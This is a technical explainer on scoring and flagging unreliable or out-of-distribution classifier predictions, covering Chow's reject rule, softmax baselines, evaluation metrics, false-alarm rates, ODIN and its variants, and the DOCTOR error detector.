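# Detecting unreliable and out-of-distribution predictions from estimates of uncertainty and error

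## What a detector of unreliable predictions has to decide

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, and a regression model predicts a number. Both return an answer for every input, even when the answer is wrong or the input resembles nothing in their training data. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of animals will still label a photograph of a house number as an animal. Detecting unreliable predictions means attaching a score to each answer and flagging the answers that should be checked before anyone acts on them. Such detectors matter most where an undetected mistake does more harm than a delay, as in medical diagnosis, where a flagged case can go to a doctor.

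The usual arrangement starts from a frozen model, one whose training is over and whose weights the detector leaves alone. A scoring function g maps each input x to a number, and a threshold τ turns that number into a decision: if g(x) ≥ τ the system passes on the model's answer, and otherwise it withholds it. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, showed that this one formula fits the stated aims of four research fields that had grown up with separate tests and separate baselines. (Some authors use a score that is high when trust should be low, and flip the inequality. Nothing else changes.)

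### Wrong, unfamiliar or uncertain

The formula doesn't specify what the score should measure. A detector can look for wrong answers, which is called misclassification detection. It can look for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data. Or it can look for uncertainty in the model, such as an output that spreads its probability over several classes. People often treat these as the same thing, and in many cases they coincide.

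Jaeger and colleagues use a hypothetical classifier that tells apes from bears to show how they come apart. Here is a version of it, with invented probabilities for the class the model chooses:

| Photograph | Model's answer | Wrong? | OOD? | Uncertain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ape of a breed absent from the training data | "ape", 0.95 | no | yes | no |
| Ordinary bear | "ape", 0.90 | yes | no | no |
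| Dim picture of a bear, of a kind common in training | "bear", 0.55 | no | no | yes |
| House number | "bear", 0.97 | yes | yes | no |

A perfect OOD detector would reject the classifier's correct prediction about the unfamiliar ape and accept its wrong prediction about the ordinary bear. Jaeger and colleagues object that much OOD research is presented as addressing classifier failures, but tests detectors against an "outlier" label that ignores whether the classifier was right. The label is also vague when the classes stay the same and only the appearance of the images changes, because nobody has defined how much variation still counts as normal.

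One response is to keep two scores. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) describe a system that accepts an answer only if the input's OOD score passes one threshold and a confidence score then passes another. An accepted OOD input counts as a failure whatever label the model gave it. They built the system partly because a change in training can improve OOD detection while making the confidence score worse at finding mistakes.

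### Two sources of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge about the best model. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word. The paper attributes epistemic uncertainty both to a badly chosen type of model and to a shortage of data for fitting it.

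To measure the split, researchers usually compare several models trained for the same task. Write p₁, …, p_M for the class probabilities that M models give for one input, p̄ for their average, and H for entropy, which is zero when all the probability sits on one class and largest when it is spread evenly. Then

H(p̄) = average of H(pₘ) + mutual information.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual models represents the aleatoric part, and the mutual information, which grows as the models disagree, represents the epistemic part. Suppose two models each predict 50/50 for a coin flip. The total is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If instead one model assigns probability 1 to heads and the other assigns probability 1 to tails, the average is still 50/50 and the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic. A single 50/50 probability vector can't distinguish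 these two cases.

By the textbook definition, more data removes epistemic uncertainty but cannot remove aleatoric uncertainty. However, which uncertainty counts as irreducible depends on how the input is described. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that two classes may overlap when the data record one feature and separate cleanly once a second feature is added. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that the textbook definition also conflicts with the mutual-information measure.

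Young's construction has two regions of inputs. All training data come from region 0, where labels are fair coin flips, while every label in region 1 equals a hidden bit. Data from region 0 carry no information about that bit, so the mutual information for a query in region 1 stays at one bit however much of that data is collected. A single labelled example from region 1 reduces it to zero. This uncertainty is epistemic by this measure, but not by the definition if "more data" means more of the same data. Inputs from region 1 are also clearly OOD. Young also proves that disagreement within an ensemble, the usual practical estimate of epistemic uncertainty, can shrink to zero while the true quantity stays positive.

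*Position* (2026) cites 2024 results by Mucsányi and colleagues in which, within the entropy decomposition above, aleatoric measures were better at OOD detection than epistemic ones, although one would expect the reverse. The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is most useful to someone choosing what data to collect next. It makes little difference to someone deciding whether to act on an answer now, because a coin toss and an unknown word carry the same 50% chance of error.

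### Chow's rule

When to withhold an answer is an old question in pattern recognition. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) supplied the rule that still anchors the subject. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs c, a number between 0 and 1. For a given input x, answering costs P(error | x) on average, while abstaining costs c. Each input adds its own term to the total, so taking the cheaper option at every input gives the lowest total cost. A classifier that always chooses the most probable class should therefore

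reject x when 1 − maxₖ P(k | x) > c,

where P(k | x) is the true probability of class k given the input. (When the two sides are equal, either choice costs the same.) With c = 0.2 the system answers only if some class has a probability above 0.8. Whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference to the decision, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out.

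The left side is the pointwise error probability, the chance that the model is wrong given this particular input. A regression model is almost never exactly right, so it counts as wrong when its prediction is off by more than a stated tolerance.

Choosing a value for c is hard when mistakes and rejections have different units, such as injuries and working hours. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare Chow's formulation with two that don't need c. One sets a maximum error rate for accepted answers and accepts as many as possible within that limit. The other sets the share of answers to accept and minimises the error rate among them. Franc and colleagues prove that all three lead to the same strategy, which is to reject the inputs with the highest expected loss, with some randomisation if many inputs tie at the boundary. They also prove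 that this strategy is optimal for any fixed classifier, however poor, provided the expected loss is calculated for that classifier.

A score therefore only has to rank inputs in the same order as the error probability, because the threshold can be set to suit the score's scale. This is why most detectors consist of a score alone and leave the threshold to whoever deploys them. *DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli et al., 2021) derives the optimal detector through hypothesis testing and arrives at the same pointwise error probability.

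Nobody knows the true probabilities P(k | x), so they have to be estimated. Chow's rule is optimal for the true probabilities, but *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that it is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors. The paper instead uses a separate threshold for each class, which gave better results on remote-sensing images. For neural networks, the estimates usually come from the softmax layer, and their errors can be large.

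### Softmax and the first baseline

A neural classifier ends by computing one raw score, or logit, zₖ for each class k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The resulting vector is the soft prediction, and its largest entry is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), also called the softmax response. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 keeps the classes in the same order but raises the MSP to 0.87. Because the exponential grows quickly, modest differences between logits produce very uneven probabilities, and the formula does not force them to be even when the input is unusual.

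*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treats detecting mistakes and detecting OOD inputs as separate problems, but proposes the MSP as the detector's score for both. It measures success by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a different meaning in each test. In the test for mistakes, it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. In the test for OOD inputs, it is the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution input has a higher score than a randomly chosen OOD input. In both tests, chance gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%.

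When MSP was used to detect mistakes, the AUROC was 97% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 93% on CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes) and 87% on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of image in a hundred classes). The average MSP of the wrong answers on these datasets was 86%, 80% and 66%, and random noise fed to the digit classifier received an average of 91%. These averages are far too high to be read as the chance of being right. MSP still ranks answers well because correct answers tend to score even higher.

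The ranking also worked for many OOD inputs, with an AUROC of 95% for separating photographs of scenes from CIFAR-10 images. It worked less well when the OOD data resembled the training data. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text reached an AUROC of only 61% on weblog text, where its average MSP was 93%. These results come from small networks in 2016 and matter now as the starting point for later comparisons. The paper also gave the field its name, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), which describes the baseline as still hard to beat. Jaeger and colleagues found the plain softmax response the best method overall in their 2022 comparison, and Li and colleagues still used it in 2026 as the score for in-distribution mistakes.

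A classifier can rank its predictions well without being well calibrated, and vice versa. It is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers with an MSP of 0.8 are right. Squaring every MSP would destroy this match but leave the AUROC unchanged, because it preserves their order. However, anyone who applies Chow's rule to the MSP with a threshold of 0.8 relies on calibration.

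### How the methods divide now

Much of the work since then has aimed to replace the single soft prediction with a more informative output. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) sorts the main methods into five families. Bayesian neural networks keep a probability distribution over the model's weights. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same network repeatedly with random units switched off. Deep ensembles train several networks independently, and a fourth family approximates them with less training. The last family limits the extra modeling to the final layer or estimates uncertainty from a single pass through the network, for instance from how densely the training data fill the region around an input.

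Gillis and Trappenberg distinguish the method that produces a set of predictions from the measure that summarises it. An ensemble's output can be summarised by the entropy of the average, the mutual information, or a pairwise measure of disagreement, so a difference between two systems may come from the measures used rather than the methods. They also call the aleatoric–epistemic split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either depending on the model class and the features. They give deep ensembles their top rating for both OOD detection and calibration, but an ensemble of M networks takes M times as much compute to train and run as a single network.

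According to the survey, OOD detection and abstention both reduce to putting a threshold on a score. Many scores are post-hoc, meaning that they are computed from a fixed classifier after training. These include the MSP, ODIN, and scores that use the logits or distances between internal features. Post-hoc scores take little compute and work with models that are impractical to retrain, but they can use only the information that the fixed model already exposes.

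### Measures of a detector

The AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working system uses only one, so papers often also report the false positive rate (FPR) at a true positive rate (TPR) of 95%. A lower FPR is better, but what it measures depends on which class is treated as positive. In OOD detection, the threshold usually accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, and the FPR is the share of OOD inputs that are also accepted, as in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). Granese and colleagues, who try to detect wrong answers, set the threshold to reject 95% of them and report the share of correct answers that are also rejected.

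Neither number reflects how accurate the classifier is. This matters when a detection method alters the classifier, because a worse classifier may make additional mistakes that are easy to detect, which raises the AUROC. Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). Coverage is the share of predictions that the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. The AURC averages the selective risk over all levels of coverage.

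Take four predictions, one of them wrong, and accept them one at a time from the most confident down. If the wrong one comes last, the error rates along the way are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, which average to 0.06. If it comes third, the average is 0.15. If it comes first, the rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the average jumps to 0.52. So one confident mistake can dominate the result, and *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) treats this as a defect. Its alternative, the AUGRC, counts accepted mistakes as a share of all predictions instead of a share of the accepted ones. It has a closed form,

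AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²,

where a is the classifier's accuracy and the AUROC is the one for mistakes. With 95% accuracy and an AUROC of 93.8%, this comes to about 0.4%: averaged over all thresholds, four predictions in a thousand are mistakes that the system accepts.

### Why most alarms can be false

Those last two figures come from Granese and colleagues, who report that softmax response on CIFAR-10 rejected 18.2% of the correct predictions when it caught 95% of the wrong ones. An AUROC near 94% sounds excellent, so the next example shows what using this detector for a day would involve.

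Suppose the classifier makes 1,000 predictions and 50 are wrong. The detector catches 95% of the errors (47 or 48) but also rejects 18% of the 950 correct answers (171). That leaves about 218 alarms to check, 78% of them false. Because correct answers outnumber errors nineteen to one, even a modest false alarm rate produces more false alarms than real ones.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Let π be the base rate, the share of all predictions that are wrong. Let TPR be the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, and FPR the share of correct answers that it flags. The probability that a flagged answer really is wrong, known as the precision, is

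P(wrong | flagged) = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

With the numbers above, the precision is 0.0475 / 0.2185, or 22%. It would fall to 5% if the classifier were wrong on only 1% of its predictions and the detector's two rates stayed the same. For half the alarms to be real at a base rate of 5%, the detector would have to flag only 5% of the correct answers while still catching 95% of the errors.

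In practice, the detector's rates change with the base rate of errors. On CIFAR-100, the classifier of Granese and colleagues was wrong 22% of the time, and softmax response had to reject 40.5% of the correct answers to catch 95% of the errors, so the formula gives a precision of about 40%. Errors were more than four times as common on CIFAR-100 and the detector separated them less well, but a larger share of the predictions it rejected were wrong.

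The AUROC shows none of this because it does not depend on the base rate. The same problem occurs whenever the thing to be detected is rare. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on detecting early signs of cancer in the oesophagus, warns that a low false-positive rate can still produce a prohibitive number of false alarms at real-world prevalence. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, an ensemble had a false-positive rate about nine times that of a single detector. If one image in a hundred were synthetic, 87% of the ensemble's alerts would be false, compared with 43% of the single detector's.

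A detector can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. In the CIFAR-10 example, the system accepts about 782 answers, of which two or three are wrong, so the error rate among accepted answers falls from 5% to 0.3%. Whether that is worth 218 checks depends on the cost c in Chow's rule. If each uncaught mistake costs 1, the classifier alone costs 50, and the classifier with the detector costs 2.5 + 218.5c. If a check costs a tenth as much as a mistake, the total is about 24, roughly half the cost without the detector. If a check costs half as much as a mistake, the total is about 112, more than twice the cost without the detector. The two options cost the same at c = 0.22, which equals the precision of the alarms. A threshold fixed to catch 95% of errors does not depend on c. When c is high, a stricter standard for raising an alarm would catch fewer mistakes but lower the total cost.

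## ODIN: temperature scaling and a small change to the input

Like the MSP baseline, ODIN (Out-of-DIstribution detector for Neural networks) computes its score from the soft prediction, but it first divides the logits by a large constant and shifts every pixel of the image by a tiny amount. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) designed it as a post-hoc score in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. The label still comes from the original image, so the classifier's accuracy does not change.

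### The procedure

For an image x and a classifier with N classes, ODIN works as follows.

1. Run the network on x to get the logits z₁, …, z_N, and note the top class ŷ.
2. Divide every logit by a temperature T and apply softmax: Sᵢ(x; T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). Write S(x; T) for the entry that belongs to ŷ.
3. Compute the gradient of log S(x; T) with respect to the pixels, and shift the image to x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇ₓ log S(x; T)).
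4. Run the network on x̃ and take the largest softmax entry, at the same T, as the final score.
5. Accept the image as in-distribution if the score is above a threshold, and flag it otherwise.

The two minus signs in step 3 cancel, so each pixel value goes up by ε if raising it would raise the score, and down by ε if lowering it would. This makes the network more confident in the class it already ranks first. The idea comes from adversarial attacks, which use the same kind of gradient to lower the score of the true class until the network makes a mistake. ODIN instead raises the score of the predicted class, so it doesn't require the true label. The step adds one backward pass and a second forward pass for every image.

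### What a high temperature changes

Dividing all the logits of one image by the same number never changes the order of its classes. It can, however, change which of two images has the higher score, and a detector depends only on that. Take a classifier with three classes (dog, cat and truck) and two images:

| Logits | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 2 | Score at T = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0) | 0.965 | 0.787 | 0.33422 |
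| (9, 6, 0) | 0.952 | 0.810 | 0.33467 |

At T = 1 the first image wins. The order flips at a temperature of about 1.5 and stays flipped from there on.

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the largest term shows why. The score becomes 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−gap/T)), where the sum runs over the other classes and each gap is the top logit minus that class's logit. At T = 1 the exponential shrinks so fast as the gap grows that the score depends almost entirely on the smallest gap. The second image has gaps of 3 and 9, which add 0.050 and 0.0001 to the denominator. The first has two gaps of 4, which add only 0.018 each, so it scores higher. At T = 1000 each exponential is very close to 1 − gap/T, so the denominators are about 3 − 8/1000 for the first image and 3 − 12/1000 for the second. The score now depends on the sum of the gaps, and the second image scores higher because its sum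 is larger.

Liang and colleagues carry the same expansion one term further. Let U₁ be the average gap and U₂ the average squared gap. For large T the score then rises and falls with

U₁ − U₂ / 2T.

They measured both quantities on a network trained on CIFAR-10. In-distribution images tended to have a larger U₁, which helps detection. But among images with the same U₁, the in-distribution ones also tended to have a larger U₂, which lowers their scores and hurts detection. In their example, a photograph of a dog had a logit for "dog" that was close to the one for "cat" and far above those for cars and trucks, so the gaps were very uneven. An image from outside the training classes had one large logit, and the rest were about equal. These are the patterns (9, 6, 0) and (4, 0, 0) from the table. A high temperature shrinks the U₂ term, so the score depends mainly on U₁.

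Once T is large, adjusting it further brings little improvement. Liang and colleagues prove that, without the input step, the detection error approaches a constant as T grows, and in their experiments the error was already flat above T = 100. At such high temperatures, the detector ranks images by the top logit minus the average of the others.

Temperature scaling was already used to calibrate classifiers, but a temperature of 1000 destroys calibration. With ten classes, every image scores barely above 0.1 whether the prediction is right or wrong, so Chow's rule with a fixed cutoff such as 0.8 would reject everything. Only the ranking of the scores is usable, so the threshold has to be chosen from data.

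### Why the input step helps

For a small enough ε, the change in the score follows from the gradient alone:

log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε · ‖∇ₓ log S(x; T)‖₁.

The last factor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient over all pixels. Each pixel moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, so the contributions add up without cancelling. Every image's score should go up, and it should go up most where this sum is largest.

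This separates the two groups only if in-distribution images have steeper gradients, which they usually did in the experiments of Liang and colleagues. The difference remained among images with the same softmax score, so the gradient carries information that the score lacks. Suppose, for example, that a familiar and an unfamiliar image both score 0.80 at T = 1, and their gradient sums are 100 and 30. A step of ε = 0.001 raises the first score to about 0.88 and the second to about 0.82, so a threshold of 0.85 now separates them.

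Temperature scaling also affects the change to the input. The gradient of log S weights each rival class by its softmax probability. At T = 1, the nearest rival gets most of the weight, while at T = 1000 all the classes get about equal weight, so the step increases the same average gap that the score measures.

It is less clear why the gradients should be steeper on familiar images. Liang and colleagues present the steeper gradients as an observation, consistent with earlier findings that small changes to in-distribution images can change their softmax scores a lot. They also found that a large ε makes detection worse, probably because the linear approximation becomes inaccurate.

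Nine years later, *How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) tested that approximation directly by running ODIN's step on four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The tests used T = 1000 and a step of 0.357 gray levels, about a third of the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can store. The score moved in the predicted direction in at least 97.8% of the images, but the typical change was only 31% to 64% of the predicted size, depending on the classifier and the image set. In every image for the two ResNets, and in at least 93% of images for the other two networks, the step was too long for the linear prediction to hold within 10%.

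So the step does raise the score, as claimed, but the formula for the size of the increase doesn't hold. The gradient at the starting point therefore doesn't fully explain the separation, even at a step size far too small to see. This doesn't refute ODIN, which only requires the score to rise more for in-distribution images than for OOD ones.

### Results on small images

Liang and colleagues trained two kinds of image classifier, DenseNet and Wide ResNet, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. As OOD images they used scenes and objects from other collections, reduced to the same 32 × 32 pixels by cropping or shrinking, as well as pure noise. A selection of their results, in per cent, with the FPR as the share of OOD images accepted at a TPR of 95%:

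| Training data | OOD images | Network | FPR, MSP → ODIN | AUROC, MSP → ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | DenseNet | 34.7 → 4.3 | 95.3 → 99.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | Wide ResNet | 38.9 → 23.4 | 92.9 → 94.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, cropped | DenseNet | 67.8 → 17.3 | 83.0 → 97.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | DenseNet | 82.2 → 44.3 | 70.4 → 90.7 |
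| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | DenseNet | 95.4 → 0.2 | 81.8 → 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 57.1 → 47.2 | 89.0 → 89.8 |
| 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | the other 20 classes | DenseNet | 84.1 → 81.1 | 76.6 → 77.8 |

The first row is the paper's headline result, and it is close to the best case. The Wide ResNet made fewer mistakes than the DenseNet on in-distribution test images (3.7% against 4.8%), but ODIN helped it much less.

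ODIN's performance also depends on how the OOD images are prepared. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, shrinking TinyImageNet photographs instead of cropping them raised ODIN's FPR from 17.3% to 44.3%. A shrunken photograph shows a whole object, as CIFAR images do, while a crop shows a patch of a scene. Liang and colleagues checked this with a statistical distance between image sets, which was 0.41 between CIFAR-100 and the crops and 0.09 between CIFAR-100 and the shrunken photographs. Detection generally got harder as the distance got smaller.

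The 20 held-out classes of CIFAR-100 are at the far end of that scale, at a distance of 0.06 from the other 80. ODIN gained almost nothing on them. The network's logits for a red pepper, a class it hadn't been trained on, were similar to its logits for an apple, a class it had, so rescaling them could do little to separate the two.

The score also helps separate correct predictions from incorrect ones, although Liang and colleagues did not design ODIN for misclassification detection. When the threshold accepted 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images, the DenseNet's accuracy was up to 98.5% on the accepted images and about 82% on the rest.

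### The tuning objection

To choose the temperature T and step size ε, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, tried ten temperatures and 21 step sizes on them, and kept the pair with the lowest FPR. They then tested on the remaining images of the same dataset, so the detector had been tuned on labelled samples of the kind of input it was meant to detect. A deployed system has no such samples, because nobody knows in advance what unfamiliar inputs it will receive.

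The temperature is less of a concern than the step size, because T = 1000 was best in the search for all five sets of scenes and objects. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the best step size ε was 0.0014 for four of those sets and zero for the fifth, the cropped scenes from the LSUN dataset. With CIFAR-100, it ranged from 0.0018 to 0.0038.

Liang and colleagues addressed this objection in an appendix, where they tuned ODIN on one OOD dataset and tested it on the others, using both networks trained on CIFAR-10. For the DenseNet, the FPR on cropped TinyImageNet was 4.3% with six of the seven tuning sets and 6.6% with the seventh, the cropped LSUN scenes. On shrunken TinyImageNet, the worst choice of tuning set raised the FPR from 7.5% to 14.9%, still far below the MSP's 40.7%. Two of the tuning sets were pure noise, which anyone can generate, and they worked as well for the DenseNet as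 most of the photo datasets did. For the Wide ResNet, tuning on noise raised the FPR on TinyImageNet by two or three percentage points.

That is a reasonable reply, but it covers only classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, for which the best step sizes were already similar. It also includes none of the hard cases in which the OOD images resemble the training data.

*No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) later found that the best ε was less stable, changing with both the OOD dataset and the training images available. When a CIFAR-100 classifier was tested on photographs of house numbers, the step size that worked best with the full training set did very badly with a small one, and the best step size for the small set did very badly with the full one. The paper also warns that an arbitrary ε above zero can make ODIN perform worse than the MSP. It left out the input step where no OOD samples were available.

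Other papers kept the tuning but used different data for it. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) tuned such methods on adversarial examples made from in-distribution images. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) provided separate OOD images for tuning in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that many later papers use. These images come from classes that appear in none of the test sets. They list ODIN as one of several methods whose developers had set parameters on test samples, which they say leads to overoptimistic results.

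### Generalized ODIN

In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) aimed to remove the need for any OOD data. They chose the step size ε from six candidates by taking the one that most raised the total score of held-out in-distribution images. They reasoned that the step raises the scores of in-distribution images more than those of OOD images, so a large increase should also mean a large separation. This is a plausible shortcut, but it doesn't measure how much the scores of OOD images rise.

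Their replacement for the temperature goes deeper. A softmax classifier gives the probability of each class on the assumption that the input belongs to one of the known classes. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(class | known, x) = P(class and known | x) / P(known | x).

If an image of something unfamiliar has a 10% chance of being in-distribution and a 9% chance of being an in-distribution dog, the classifier's confidence in "dog" is 0.09 / 0.10, or 90%. Hsu and colleagues build this fraction into the network by writing each logit as zᵢ(x) = hᵢ(x) / q(x), where hᵢ and q are learned functions of the same internal features. The divisor q acts like a temperature that depends on the input. After training, they drop q and use the largest hᵢ as the detector's score.

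The paper acknowledges that h and q are not guaranteed to take on their intended meanings, since the network is trained without OOD images. The method also loses one of ODIN's main advantages because it needs a classifier trained with the new structure. On CIFAR-100, this structure lowered the DenseNet's accuracy by about one percentage point.

The experiments give a rough idea of how much the original ODIN had gained from tuning. The figures are again the percentage of OOD images accepted, all with a DenseNet:

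| Training data and OOD images | MSP | ODIN, tuned on OOD data | ODIN, no OOD data | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 59.5 | 13.8 | 51.3 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet shrunk | 52.6 | 7.6 | 48.1 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 81.1 | 29.4 | 64.7 | 23.0 |
| CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet shrunk | 77.7 | 57.4 | 40.6 | 6.7 |

In three of the four rows, ODIN lost most or much of its advantage over the MSP without the OOD data. When the classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, the untuned version had a lower AUROC than the MSP on all five sets of scenes and objects. In the last row, the untuned version did better than the tuned one. Hsu and colleagues copied the tuned figures from an earlier paper, so the networks were not identical, and they tried values of ε up to 0.08, whereas Liang and colleagues stopped at 0.004. Either difference could explain the reversal,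 and both make the comparison less exact than it appears in the table.

In a second experiment, Hsu and colleagues compared how well these detectors pick up new kinds of object and new styles of picture. They trained a classifier on photographs of 173 kinds of object. On photographs of 172 other kinds, the MSP had an AUROC of 75.1%, while untuned ODIN and Generalized ODIN both had about 70%. On quick line drawings of the familiar objects, the MSP had 78.8% and the other two had more than 96%. Both versions of ODIN were much better at detecting a new style of picture than a new kind of object, which is the opposite of what someone trying to catch unknown objects would want.

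### ODIN in comparisons from 2026

ODIN is still a standard baseline, and its rank depends heavily on the network. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, compared 15 post-hoc detectors on four ImageNet classifiers, two of them convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and RegNet) and two of them transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). They ran all 15 without OOD data for tuning. These are the AUROCs, averaged over harder and easier OOD sets:

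| Network | MSP | ODIN | Best of the 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 88.9 (SCALE) |
| RegNet | 87.1 | 89.4 | 92.8 (GEN) |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.8 | 70.2 | 85.2 (CADRef) |
| Swin-T | 81.5 | 70.7 | 85.4 (CADRef) |

SCALE rescales the activations late in the network, GEN computes a generalised entropy of the soft prediction, and CADRef compares an image's internal features with those typical of its predicted class. ODIN's average score over the four networks is 78.1, which ranks twelfth. Plain MSP, which ODIN was meant to improve on, averages 82.3 and ranks eighth.

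ODIN still scores slightly higher than the MSP on the convolutional networks. For ResNet-50, the improvement comes entirely from the easier OOD sets, where ODIN scores 89.5 and the MSP 85.2. On the harder sets, ODIN scores about one point lower than the MSP, which fits the pattern in the older results. On the transformers, it scores about ten points lower. The change to the input can't fully explain this gap, because the energy score, which combines all the logits and doesn't change the image, also drops on the ViT, to 70.7.

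Gursoy and Mansard define the FPR as the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones, which reverses the roles of the two groups in Liang and colleagues' definition. On the ViT, ODIN flagged 88% of ordinary ImageNet images at that setting and the MSP flagged 67%, so neither would be usable there.

Gursoy and Mansard also tested the detectors on images that an attacker had altered to fool the classifier. Averaged over ten attacks on ResNet-50, ODIN's AUROC was 47.8% and the MSP's was 59.6%. Chance is 50%, so ODIN rated an altered image as more normal than an original one slightly more often than not.

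ODIN performs better on small images. *Catalyst* (2026), which introduces a newer detector, reports AUROCs of 95.2% for ODIN, 91.3% for the MSP and 94.2% for the energy score with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, ODIN reaches 84.8%, the MSP 76.7% and the energy score 83.5%. The best version of the new detector reaches 97.1% on CIFAR-10, so ODIN is no longer the best method there either, but it still improves on the MSP for the kind of data and network on which Liang and colleagues reported the improvement.

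ODIN's extra passes through the network add a modest amount of time. In a timing test by Gursoy and Mansard on CIFAR-10, ODIN took 39 seconds and the MSP took 26, while a detector that searches for the nearest training images took 380. A later detector, *VMF-GOS* (2026), applies ODIN's shift to each test image but then computes an energy score instead of the softmax score. It is designed for training sets in which some classes are much rarer than others.

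## DOCTOR: estimating the chance of error from the whole soft prediction

DOCTOR scores an input using all the entries of its soft prediction, whereas the MSP and ODIN use only the largest. It is designed to detect wrong answers rather than unfamiliar inputs. Granese and colleagues first derive the best possible detector of wrong answers, assuming every relevant probability is known. They then replace the part that is unknown in practice with a quantity computed from a frozen classifier's output.

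### The optimal detector

Let p₀(x) be the probability density of the inputs that the classifier gets right, and p₁(x) the density of those it gets wrong. Given an input x, the detector has to decide which of the two distributions it came from. The optimal detector rejects the answer when

p₁(x) / p₀(x) > γ,

where a larger γ means fewer rejections. This is a likelihood-ratio test. By a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other detector with the same rate of false rejections catches more errors.

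Bayes' rule turns the ratio into something more familiar. Write Pe(x) for the pointwise error probability and π for the share of all predictions that are wrong. Then

p₁(x) / p₀(x) = [Pe(x) / (1 − Pe(x))] · [(1 − π) / π].

The second factor is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by the likelihood ratio gives the same order as ranking them by Pe(x). The test therefore rejects an input when Pe(x) exceeds a threshold, which is Chow's rule derived without assigning costs.

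Even this detector makes mistakes if the two distributions overlap. Let ε₀ be the share of correct answers that a detector rejects and ε₁ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Granese and colleagues prove that every detector satisfies

ε₀ + ε₁ ≥ 1 − TV, where TV = ½ ∫ |p₁(x) − p₀(x)| dx.

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For each input x, rejecting it adds p₀(x) to the sum of the two rates, and accepting it adds p₁(x). A detector minimizes the sum by choosing the smaller of the two for every input, which is the test with γ = 1. These smaller values add up to 1 − TV.

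Here is an invented example with three kinds of image and a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the correct answers | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Share of the wrong answers | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Chance of error, Pe | 0.7% | 7.3% | 24% |

The total variation distance is 0.6, so the two error rates must add up to at least 40%. Rejecting the medium and hard images reaches this minimum, because it rejects 30% of the correct answers and accepts 10% of the wrong ones. Rejecting only the hard images rejects 10% of the correct answers and accepts 40% of the wrong ones, for a total of 50%.

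With γ = 1, the threshold on Pe(x) equals π, the classifier's average error rate. The detector in the example therefore rejects the medium images, even though the classifier gets 93% of them right. The sum ε₀ + ε₁ gives equal weight to a percentage point of rejected correct answers and a percentage point of missed errors, although correct answers are nineteen times as common as errors. Someone who knows the cost of a check would choose a different γ.

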